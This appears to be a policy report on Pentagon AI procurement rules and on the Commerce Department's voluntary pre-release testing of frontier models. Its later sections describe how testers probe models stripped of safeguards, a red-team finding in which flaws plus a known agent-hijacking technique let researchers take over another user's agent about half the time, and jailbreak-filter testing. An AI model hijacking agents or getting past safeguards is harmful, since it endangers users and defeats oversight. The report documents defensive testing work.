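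His answer is consistent with the evidence in Lin's case. A company that cannot see prompts cannot find out which targets its model helped assess unless the military tells it. This also weakens the idea that a supplier can take responsibility for how the military uses its product, however strict its policy is.

Even with full information, Anthropic might have had no breach to report. A strike that a person approved would probably fall outside a ban on autonomous warfare, even if Claude had suggested the target. The usage policy also expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The two limits at the center of the dispute would therefore do little about more ordinary dangers, such as a model repeating an outdated entry in a target database to an officer too rushed to check it.

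Trade secrecy and national security still hide much of the technology companies' part in US strikes, as The Intercept notes. The public doesn't know whether Claude handled any information about the school, what staff asked it, what it output or who checked the result. The public also doesn't know whether the tests before deployment covered this kind of task. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the model made a mistake, produced a warning that people ignored, or had nothing to do with the strike.

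## REAN Cloud, the Army headset and Palantir: from prototype to large purchase

Thunderforge and the 2025 agreements with AI companies can each lead to a much larger purchase from the same company without a new competition. The rule that allows this, section 4022(f) of title 10, saves months and gives companies a reason to take on small prototypes. It also lets a competition over a few million dollars decide who receives hundreds of millions.

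### How a prototype becomes a production award

If an agency used competitive procedures to choose a company for a prototype, and the company completed it successfully, the agency can negotiate a follow-on production award with that company alone. The award can be a FAR contract or another agreement outside the FAR. The U.S. Code defines follow-on production broadly enough to include software, since it covers work to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement the results" of the prototype for continued or expanded use.

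The law does not define successful completion or require an independent test. At DIU, the program manager and the agreements officer decide whether a prototype project was completed successfully. Congress set a stricter requirement in a separate rule that also lets the military services put a prototype into production without the usual competition. A service that uses that rule must have shown that the prototype works in a relevant setting, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4424*.

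If the department expects a production award to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that the project met the legal conditions and that the award is essential to critical national security objectives. By law, only the military services' acquisition executives, two under secretaries, and the directors of DIU, DARPA and the Missile Defense Agency can make this finding. The head of CDAO is not among them, so a follow-on of that size to the 2025 AI agreements would need approval from outside that office. One of the two under secretaries, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic.

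The official has to notify Congress of a billion-dollar production award only when making it, but must give 30 days' notice before awarding a prototype of the same size.

### REAN Cloud's $950 million agreement

GAO's bid protest decision *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018) details how the rule can go wrong. The Army was buying cloud services rather than AI, but it used DIU's process and an earlier version of the same law.

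In January 2017, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, began looking for an automated way to move its old software to the cloud after some of its servers were damaged. DIU agreed to help if the command paid and if the competition also covered similar problems elsewhere in the department. It combined the needs of three organizations in one notice and posted it for less than two weeks. Twenty-one companies sent briefs, four gave presentations, and two were invited to propose a prototype. REAN Cloud, a Virginia company, won an agreement to move up to six applications to Amazon's commercial cloud within six months.

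| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Prototype agreement | $2.4 million |
| August 2017 | Army adds work on "enclaves", or groups of linked applications | $9.0 million in total |
| December 2017 | Command estimates the cost of production | $116.8 million |
| February 2018 | Army signs the production agreement | Up to $950 million |
| March 2018 | Senior officials order a cut after Oracle's protest | Up to $65 million |

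The production ceiling was about eight times the government's estimate. Officials chose that ceiling because other defense agencies had shown interest in placing orders. The first order, for $14.1 million, included work on classified systems, but more than two months later REAN still lacked certification to operate in a classified environment. When the Army published the award, it listed the value as $950,000.

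Oracle, which sells competing cloud services, protested eight days after that notice. The department told DIU to limit the agreement to Transportation Command and cut its value. But changing the agreement's ceiling also required REAN's signature, so the written ceiling remained $950 million.

### Why GAO upheld the protest

The Army argued that Oracle had no right to complain because it had not sent DIU a brief. GAO disagreed, because the notice had not described what the Army later bought. For example, DIU had asked for geospatial services that Transportation Command did not want, and had mentioned government and on-site clouds when the command wanted a commercial one. DIU's standing solicitation mentioned "possible follow-on production", but GAO found this too vague to tell companies what they could win. Oracle could plausibly say that it would have competed if it had known.

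GAO rejected one of Oracle's main arguments, that moving software to a commercial cloud was not a real prototype, and accepted the department's broad definition of a prototype.

Oracle won on two other points. The law at the time allowed a follow-on award only if the prototype agreement provided for one, and REAN's agreement did not mention production. The Army pointed to the standing solicitation, but the law required the provision to be in the signed agreement.

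REAN also had not finished the prototype. The Army had added the enclave work to the agreement but left it out when deciding whether the project was complete. Yet it relied on that addition to argue that the agreement had not expired. GAO found these positions inconsistent and recommended that the Army end the production agreement. The Army could then hold a competition, justify a contract without one, or check whether it could still lawfully use an other transaction.

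Transportation Command, the customer waiting to buy more, had itself decided that the prototype was successful. It may well have been right about the quality of REAN's work on the six applications, which GAO did not assess. But nobody outside the purchase had to confirm that judgment before the Army signed an agreement with a ceiling more than 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype.

The production agreement also lacked the clause that gives GAO access to a company's records. The agreements officer called this an "oversight". The Army later argued that another clause, which let its own officials inspect REAN's records, satisfied the purpose of the law, but GAO did not need to decide whether it did.

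### What Congress changed afterward

Congress amended the rule less than three months after the decision and has returned to it several times.

| Year | Change to follow-on production |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The department can approve production when one prototype or one consortium subproject is complete; high-level approvals now apply to production awards as well as prototypes |
| 2022 | An award can go ahead even if the request for proposals did not mention production; one approval test applies above $100 million |
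| 2023 | Conditions such as participation by a nontraditional contractor apply only to the original prototype |
| 2024 | Production can come through one or more separate awards; Congress adds a definition of follow-on production |
| 2025 | Spelling correction only |

The Army had argued that the approval thresholds covered only prototypes, so a production award of any size could be made without that approval. The 2018 act applied the thresholds to production awards too. Four years later, Congress replaced the thresholds for production awards with the current test.

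The other changes mostly favor the department. Since 2024 the law has allowed it to make "separate awards" for production instead of providing for production in the prototype agreement. On a plain reading, this removes the first of GAO's two reasons for upholding Oracle's protest, though an agreements officer would still be wise to include a production clause. The 2022 change also makes it harder for a company to complain that it did not know production might follow. Companies now have to treat any small prototype competition as a possible competition for all the work that follows.

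The law still requires the project to be finished. An agreement that officials enlarge halfway through, as the Army did with REAN's, could still fail to meet that requirement, although the 2018 wording about "an individual prototype" leaves room for argument. The U.S. Code in force in September 2026 had no further changes to section 4022(f).

### Which protests GAO and the courts hear

GAO can review whether an agency had the right to use an other transaction, including for a follow-on award, as it did in Oracle's case. It will not decide whether a FAR contract would have been a better choice, and it generally will not review how officials judged proposals for an other transaction. If the production award is a FAR contract, GAO's ordinary jurisdiction should apply, but a competitor would still have to show that the agency misused the exception from competition.

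A valid protest can fail because it was filed too late. A company has ten days to file from when it knew, or should have known, the basis of its protest. GAO also refused to consider whether DIU's procedures were competitive, because Oracle should have objected to the terms of the solicitation much earlier. A company therefore has to challenge a flawed competition while only a small prototype is at stake, before it knows how large the production award will be.

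The position in court is less settled, because judges have disagreed about their jurisdiction. Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 2371b* lists related cases in the Court of Federal Claims from 2019, 2021 and 2025, and one in Arizona's federal district court from 2019. A company that wants to sue may first have to litigate whether it has chosen the right court.

Incumbents can use protests to hold on to business, and GAO took 100 days to decide Oracle's case, but newcomers use protests too. Shortly before the 2016 election, a Court of Federal Claims judge ordered the Pentagon to reverse course in a major procurement that the data software company Palantir had challenged, according to Fortune's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement*. In May 2026, Axios reported that Palantir was protesting again because the Defense Intelligence Agency had refused to consider a commercial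 product for its data analysis system. A company shut out of a prototype agreement would have fewer arguments to make in a protest.

### The Army headset

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, shows the risk of moving to production too early. It is a commercial Microsoft headset that the company modified for soldiers, with a display, sensors and a computer worn on the body. The Army wanted it to help soldiers understand their surroundings, make decisions and find targets, and gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion.

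Hardware and software problems then caused delays, and the Army cut back the program and the value of the agreement. GAO reported in its 2025 review of other transactions that the Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025. The Army planned to hold a competition to design a new version and to sign at least one new agreement by the end of September 2025, which would return the project to the prototype stage.

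A contract ceiling does not oblige the government to spend the full amount, so the Army could stop after spending $1.4 billion, about 6 percent of the $21.9 billion ceiling. It lost most of the benefit it had expected from that money and several years in which it might have worked with another company, though some of what it learned should carry over to the new design.

The headset's commercial success was weak evidence that the military version would work, because soldiers would use it in much harder conditions than those in an office or a factory. Its commercial origin nevertheless made it look like a good candidate for a production agreement. An AI model's popularity with private customers is likewise weak evidence that it will work in military use.

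The choice of agreement was probably not the main cause of the trouble. Officials told GAO that a well-written agreement can't make up for a badly planned purchase, and GAO's other examples support this view. The department used a prototype agreement and then a production agreement for its background investigation system, which was repeatedly delayed. GAO had found that the agency in charge lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. GAO reported no such difficulty with a production agreement for a commercial rifle sight, a far simpler product.

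### What happens to most prototypes

The department can't say how many of its prototypes have led to production. It records production awards made as other transactions, which came to about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but has no reliable record of FAR contracts that followed prototypes. Officials collect those by hand for an annual report to Congress. GAO checked the fiscal 2023 report and found that only seven of the 48 contracts listed were FAR production contracts. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements.

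Officials blamed a missing field in the form they had sent out. They had also discussed changing the main procurement database but had not treated it as a priority. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to build a proper tracking system. Without one, no one can show how often prototype agreements deliver something the military later uses.

GAO's closer review of 18 weapon programs suggests that the follow-on rule is less common for complex hardware than its reputation implies. Only two programs planned to use it. Ten were moving to standard contracts, two satellite programs intended to keep buying through new prototype agreements, and four had no settled plan. The 18 programs are not a representative sample. One of the two that chose the follow-on rule was mostly software, and its officials thought the rule suited their smaller project better than it would a large piece of hardware.

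Officials said they avoided the rule because many weapons need more development after the prototype, along with factories and supply chains, and because the rule has no provisions for maintenance. Some Army officials had wanted production agreements, but their leaders told them the programs were too expensive for such agreements.

Switching to a FAR contract also has drawbacks. Gathering cost data and meeting other requirements delayed one program by up to three months. In another case, the main contractor bought a nontraditional supplier that had trouble with the government's accounting requirements. The purchase solved the accounting problem but left the department with one fewer independent company.

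The proposed FoRGED Act would have let the department sign production agreements for some technology without a prototype first. Officials told GAO that this could attract more companies but would remove the stage that shows whether the technology works. Congress did not add the change to section 4022 in December 2025.

### Palantir's no-bid work

By comparison, the department buys much of Palantir's software under the FAR without competition. On July 31, 2025, the Army merged 75 contracts into one enterprise agreement with the company. The agreement has a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years, includes volume discounts, and lets other defense agencies buy through it (U.S. Army, 2025).

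The Army has a good case for the deal. Its offices had bought Palantir products on different terms over several years. Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official quoted in Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025), asked whether the Army had "bought the same thing more than once" at different prices. A single agreement also avoids reseller fees and gives the Army more bargaining power than dozens of separate offices had.

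Purchasing records indicate that these are FAR contracts. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-N0018926FZ079* lists a fixed-price order for Palantir licenses that the Navy placed without competition, citing FAR 6.302-1, the exception for something only one company can provide. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039 W56KGY26F0031* lists the same exception for an Army order worth up to $38.7 million in March 2026, although it also labels the order "full & open". Both orders fall under one parent contract. It is probably the enterprise agreement, because its number points to fiscal 2025 and both services use it to buy Palantir products.

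On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a one-page memo with the subject "Funding Palantir". He told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through the end of 2028. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* noted that Feinberg named no contract and gave no legal reason for avoiding competition.

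The memo was not an award, and the contract type for any new spending is not public. Officials could place orders under the existing Army agreement, which would be FAR purchases. To award a new contract without competition, a contracting officer would have to justify the decision in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Register that Feinberg might simply have been asking for ideas, but Williams still thought the missing reference to the competition requirement was a bad sign.

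A department official told DefenseScoop that such memos are "standard practice" and go out for many suppliers, but declined to name another one. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* also cited two unnamed sources who said a program that places private-sector executives inside military procurement had influenced the memo. Feinberg credited Palantir's software with helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, which would be a good reason to buy more if the results hold up.

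President Trump has reported a Palantir holding of at least $1 million, and at least 100 administration officials have some investment in the company, according to ProPublica data cited by The Next Web. Feinberg's disclosures do not list a Palantir holding. None of this shows that anyone's investments affected the memo, but the holdings make a public written justification more valuable.

To award a no-bid FAR contract, an official has to explain why competition is unnecessary now. A follow-on production award relies instead on an earlier competition and a completed prototype. The prototype can be better evidence that the product works, but the earlier competition may have been small or long ago, and it may have covered a narrower need, as in REAN's case.

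Federal agencies made about half of their $3.2 billion in commitments to Palantir since 2024 through contracts awarded without competition, according to data that Defense One cited. Agencies can skip competition when only one supplier is capable of the work. This exception can become easier to justify the longer an agency uses a supplier, even if several companies could have done the original job.

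### How dependence on one supplier forms

Agencies usually come to depend on a product through ordinary decisions that make it more useful. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts battlefield data and AI analysis on a shared map. Every combatant command was using it by March 2026, when Feinberg moved to give it stable funding as a formal program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The department then asked for more than $1.5 billion in its 2027 budget to expand access.

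**Data** is often the first difficulty in leaving a supplier's system. The government may own every record it puts in, but staff spend months cleaning the records, linking them and deciding who may see what. If the supplier's software stores those links and permissions in its own format, exporting the raw records loses much of that work.

**Interfaces** add to the cost of replacing a product because other systems depend on it. Suppose 40 military databases and applications exchange data with it. A competitor has to rebuild and test 40 connections, and security officials may have to approve them again, before users notice any benefit. Published interfaces that other companies are allowed to use make this much cheaper.

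Intellectual property terms determine what the government can keep. A software license normally lets it use a product but not own the code or give it to a competitor. That is reasonable for a product the company developed with its own money. Rights are harder to settle for features and workflows that the government paid to add, or for a version of an AI model that the company trained further on military data. An agency may own the data but have no right to the resulting model weights, so changing suppliers could mean paying for the training again.

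**Trained staff** are the least visible part. Planners learn to use one system, and the supplier's engineers learn how the command works. The Army's $38.7 million order included field representatives as well as licenses. Such staff can make software far more effective, but a competitor's staff would need time to learn the same things.

Other transactions could help with all of this if officials negotiate data exports, interface rights and ownership of new features from the start. A commercial FAR contract may not help much if the agency accepts the supplier's usual license.

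Cost information gives the government some protection once competitors are gone. On August 18, 2026, two weeks after the Palantir memo, the deputy secretary ordered contracting officers to get actual cost information, including from subcontractors, for deals of $10 million or more. The Department of War's *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026) exempts commercial off-the-shelf items and does not mention other transactions. Standard AI software would therefore probably be exempt, while a product heavily modified for the military might not be.

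Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, written about an early version of the December 2025 defense act, argues that cutting cost disclosures and testing requirements would leave the department less able to negotiate prices or check companies' promises. The argument about testing applies fully to commercial AI. Cost data is less helpful there, because most of the expense of software goes into developing it and an extra user may cost the company very little. Officials would often learn more from a competing offer or the price private customers pay for the same product.

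### When to compete again

A new competition takes staff time and delays the product, and the military may have to run two systems while it switches. The new supplier may also be worse. If a prototype has worked well and soldiers need it soon, it does little good to make them wait while officials repeat a contest that the same company will probably win. Companies would also have less reason to risk their own money on a prototype if success only let them compete again.

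A rule that lets an agency buy without a new competition can work well for a modest first order but be expensive for a ten-year purchase. Suppose a new competition costs the government $5 million, and buying without one raises the price by 5 percent. On a $20 million production award, competing would save only $1 million, so the government should stay with the existing supplier. On a $950 million award, competing would save $47.5 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out the harm from delay, which could outweigh everything else in a war.

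The government can also keep companies competing during the prototype stage. The Space Force signed agreements with four teams in 2023 for software to control missile warning satellites, and plans to award production in 2028. It can compare working products before choosing one, then use the follow-on rule to award production without holding a new competition. CDAO could do the same with its four AI companies if it tests their models on the same tasks.

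Paying for several prototypes costs more at first, and some technology is too expensive to develop four times. In those cases, officials could limit the first production award to the uses the prototype tested and set a date for a new competition before expanding it. They could also ask for production prices and the right to move data while at least two companies are still competing. REAN's prototype proposal did not mention production, so the Army was dealing with only one company when it negotiated the $950 million agreement.

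## The Commerce Department's agreements to test AI models before release

The Commerce Department may already have tested a new frontier model by the time a federal agency considers buying it. CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests whether models have abilities that could threaten national security. It buys nothing from the companies that make the models, and they give it access voluntarily under agreements whose full terms are not public.

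### Memoranda, CRADAs and "agreements"

NIST works with AI companies under two kinds of document. A memorandum of understanding states how the parties will cooperate, often with few or no enforceable duties. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is governed by a statute that sets rules on inventions and confidential information.

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release.

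On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, calls them only "agreements". NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", so those two are still memoranda of understanding.

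The three newer deals are probably memoranda too. NIST presented them as an expansion of the same work, and it had used the word "CRADA" in the headline when CAISI signed one with the nonprofit OpenMined six weeks earlier. This is a guess based on the wording of press releases.

| Partner | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, since renegotiated) | Memoranda of understanding | Testing before and after release; joint research |
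| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | "Agreements"; NIST has not named the legal form | Testing before and after release; joint research |
| Members of the NIST AI Consortium | CRADA, with rare exceptions | Shared research on how to measure AI |
| OpenMined (March 2026) | CRADA | Ways to test AI without exposing confidential data or models |

An agreement's form affects what the public can find out. A CRADA lets a laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for years. A memorandum provides no such protection, so NIST would have to rely on ordinary Freedom of Information Act exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. NIST has kept the memoranda themselves private, and in 2024 a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" as the reason, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*.

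### What consortium members agree to

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 organizations joined. It now calls the group the NIST AI Consortium. Members work together on guidelines, standards and methods for measuring AI, and each must sign a CRADA unless the law prevents it.

The consortium does not test its members' products. NIST states this in the wording it gives members for public use, where it also disclaims any endorsement. Membership shows that a company is interested in AI measurement, but a government buyer should not treat it as a sign that NIST has examined the company's model.

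Members of NIST's AI Consortium offer expertise, products, data or models. NIST screens applicants and selects qualified ones on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, require each member to name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly. New staff cannot contribute until an amendment is signed. This is a lot of paperwork for a large company, but it gives NIST a record of who took part if someone later suspects a leak or a conflict of interest.

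**Confidential information.** NIST does not treat anything in applicants' letters of interest as proprietary, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. Once a member signs, the CRADA statute protects its trade secrets from disclosure by the government, but not by the hundreds of other members, who may include its competitors. Developers are therefore likely to keep unreleased models out of the consortium and show them to CAISI under separate agreements.

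The statute's patent rules probably matter less here than in most CRADAs, because the consortium's main products are meant for anyone to use. For example, one task group writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that go to private standards bodies.

In public, members may describe their role only with a short paragraph that NIST has written. They can repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles and similar pieces for clearance. NIST has said it will take "appropriate action" against members that exceed these limits.

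These limits stop a company from advertising its membership as a government endorsement. They could also discourage a university or nonprofit from saying publicly that the consortium's work has gone wrong. NIST could prevent false endorsements with a narrower rule that left members free to criticize.

The FAQs do not deal with liability or with how a member leaves. Those terms are a matter for the CRADA itself.

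### How NIST changed the consortium's purpose

In early March 2025, NIST sent consortium members a revised CRADA. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, a repost of a Wired story, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to bring. The earlier version had also encouraged technical work to find and fix discriminatory behavior in models, while the new one asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

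The researcher Genevieve Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, called the change short-sighted and linked its language to an executive order from that January. As her title suggests, bias in a model can be a measurable technical fault. For example, if a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, a tester can count the errors without taking a political position. An elected administration is entitled to set research priorities. Testers can measure political slant too, but it is harder to define because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

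NIST made a second revision in May 2026, removing "Safety" from the consortium's name and widening its aims to include AI adoption and the use of US-developed technology. Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST said in its press release that they must sign an amendment, but wrote in the abstract of its formal notice, NIST (2026), only that they "may be asked" to. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members with active CRADAs.

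The task groups have changed less than the name suggests. NIST is restarting the group on chemical and biological security. Another will work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models. The other four cover testing standards, the labeling of risks, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting models and data. NIST expected the work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies it had slowed.

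The revisions also show how much control NIST has over a CRADA of this kind. A member that joined in 2024 to work on fairness had to accept new priorities or give up its place. NIST can also set up separate groups for national security research and choose their members at its sole discretion.

### How CAISI tests a model

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because refusals can conceal a model's capabilities. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about attacking a power station, but answers 80 of them correctly once the developer removes its safeguards. A tester who saw only the public version would badly underestimate what the model can do. Testers can use the unprotected version to estimate how much harm could follow if someone got around the safeguards, but they have to test the finished product to learn how hard that would be.

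Evaluators from across the government can take part in the testing. CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies focus on AI and national security and regularly give feedback. Some outside companies, including Scale AI, also help. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, so officials can presumably ask questions based on secret information without revealing it to the developer.

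After testing a model, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST says the aim is "voluntary product improvements". It also wants the government to understand what AI can do and how US models compare with foreign ones.

Most of this work concerns dangerous abilities. A model could be harmless in CAISI's tests because it is bad at hacking, and also be bad at the job an agency wants it for. CAISI's results can help an agency with security, but the agency still has to validate the model for its own use.

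The CRADA with OpenMined addresses an obstacle to all such tests. Developers do not want to hand over their models, and the government does not want to hand over its test questions, because a company could train on them. OpenMined makes open-source software, including PySyft, that lets one organization run computations on another's data without copying it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential.

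If the method works, CAISI could use secret questions more freely, and companies that refuse to share their model weights would have less reason to limit testing. CAISI would still need a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company later sells. The CRADA covers research that NIST expects to inform voluntary standards, so it does not oblige any developer to accept this kind of test.

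### What the tests have found

The most detailed public result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI describes it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, CAISI's researchers found security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first considered "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents by corrupting the information they use to decide what to do. The combination let the researchers take over another user's agent about half the time.

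A 50 percent success rate is very high for a repeatable attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in four tries about 94 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws. Its own engineers had seen the same weaknesses and dismissed them, which is good evidence for outside testing. The testers found the danger by combining traditional hacking with an attack on the AI, and a team that specialized in only one could easily have missed it.

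Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the company deployed them. Testing several versions is more useful than a single test at the end because the testers can check whether a fix worked and whether it created a new vulnerability. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its defenses.

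The British institute also worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it non-public safeguard prototypes, along with test models that lacked the usual protections. This gave the UK government the same kind of deep access that CAISI describes.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total is hard to interpret because the agreements cover tests before release, tests afterward and other research, and NIST did not say how many evaluations were of each kind. A two-day check of one ability and a two-month study of a whole system could also each count as one evaluation. NIST did not report how many serious problems CAISI found or how many of them developers fixed.

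CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as Axios noted. DeepSeek releases its model weights, so anyone can test its models without the company's permission, and CAISI had no confidential partnership to protect. For the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, the companies decided how much to disclose about themselves. Both described problems they had since dealt with, but a company has much less reason to publish a problem it decided not to address.

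### Testing without the power to delay a release

A company can release a model even if CAISI finds a serious flaw in it the day before. The government can warn the company, alert other agencies and avoid buying the model. Officials could also try to embarrass the company publicly, though a promise of confidentiality might limit what they could reveal.

Axios reported in May 2026 that officials were considering government clearance of new models before release. But on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

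The order set up another voluntary process instead. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The benchmarks determine which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Commerce Department is not one of the three, so its agreements are no longer the government's only route to early testing.

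Officials have kept the framework as private as the memoranda. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. The White House finalized the framework that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Classifying the benchmarks makes sense because attackers could learn from them what the government fears most, but this does not justify withholding basic rules, such as how long the government has to test a model and what happens if it finds a problem.

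Because testers can't delay a release, they also have little control over how long they have to test. A developer racing a competitor can give them a model a few days before launch, or change the model after they finish. Even a skilled team can test less in three days than in six weeks. The public has no general way to know how long the testing lasted, because a company can truthfully say that CAISI tested its model either way.

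A mandatory system would also have drawbacks. Models change every few months and expert testers are scarce, so waiting for approval could delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. The system would not bind foreign developers that release their weights online. A government that could block a model could also use that power to punish a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this a practical concern.

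### Is candor worth the secrecy?

Supporters of the voluntary agreements can point out that companies have let officials examine unreleased models without their safeguards. A model in this form is sensitive and more dangerous than the version the public would get, and a developer might share it less willingly if the same officials could stop its release or if every finding became public. Its lawyers would want to approve each exchange, and its engineers would have less reason to mention a weakness that the testers had missed. A detailed regulation might also fail to keep up with the technology, whereas NIST says it wrote the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to do so.

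CAISI's access depends on the companies' continued willingness to cooperate. The 2024 and 2026 announcements name only five developers, and losing one would leave a large gap in what the government knows. Officials deciding whether to publish a harsh finding, or how hard to press for a fix, have to consider whether the company will offer its next model for testing. There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a result for this reason, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

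Companies also have reasons to stay. They get free help from government specialists, some of whom know about threats that private testers do not. They can tell customers that the government has examined their models, and they may hope that cooperating will keep Congress from passing stricter rules. These incentives are probably strong enough to keep a leading company from leaving suddenly, but they do less to stop a company in the program from giving testers less time or an easier version of its model.

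The commerce secretary has made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, and NIST's wider AI program promotes American technology. Helping the industry while also testing its models can make it awkward for CAISI to announce a serious failure by a leading US company. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days, shortly before Chris Fall took over. A director from a company that CAISI tests would have had a conflict of interest to manage, but people with the right skills often come from those companies.

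The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should insist on evidence that others can verify before accepting high-stakes AI, rather than rely on faith in institutions. CAISI could partly meet this standard without losing the companies' trust. After each release, it could publish the model's name, the version it tested, how long it had for testing, the subjects it covered and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. This information would be of little help to an attacker, but it would let federal buyers distinguish a thorough test from a brief one and let Congress see whether CAISI's access was shrinking.

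An agency buying AI also has leverage that CAISI lacks, because it can make thorough testing a condition of a contract or prototype agreement and refuse to deploy a model until the testers have finished. These conditions would not stop a company from releasing the model to the public, but they would give it a financial reason to cooperate.

### The White House accord and its outside auditors

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

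The accord covers a different group from CAISI's testing agreements. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but is not among the six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not in NIST's 2024 or 2026 announcements.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that the White House then published:

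| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

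The controls are supposed to monitor the alignment of models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This could fill a gap in CAISI's work, because a test before release covers one version of a model for a limited time, while a team inside the company can watch its models every day, including those it never releases.

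The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will check. That could work well if the auditors help make the standards strict and measurable, but they could also end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. The board committees might meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be no record of compliance to review.

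The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House's summary does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditors can see, or whether anyone outside the company will read their reports. Each company will hire its own auditor and presumably pay it, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where a firm that is too strict may lose a client. Laws and regulators limit that conflict in finance, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces mainly bad publicity and the displeasure of an administration that also buys AI.

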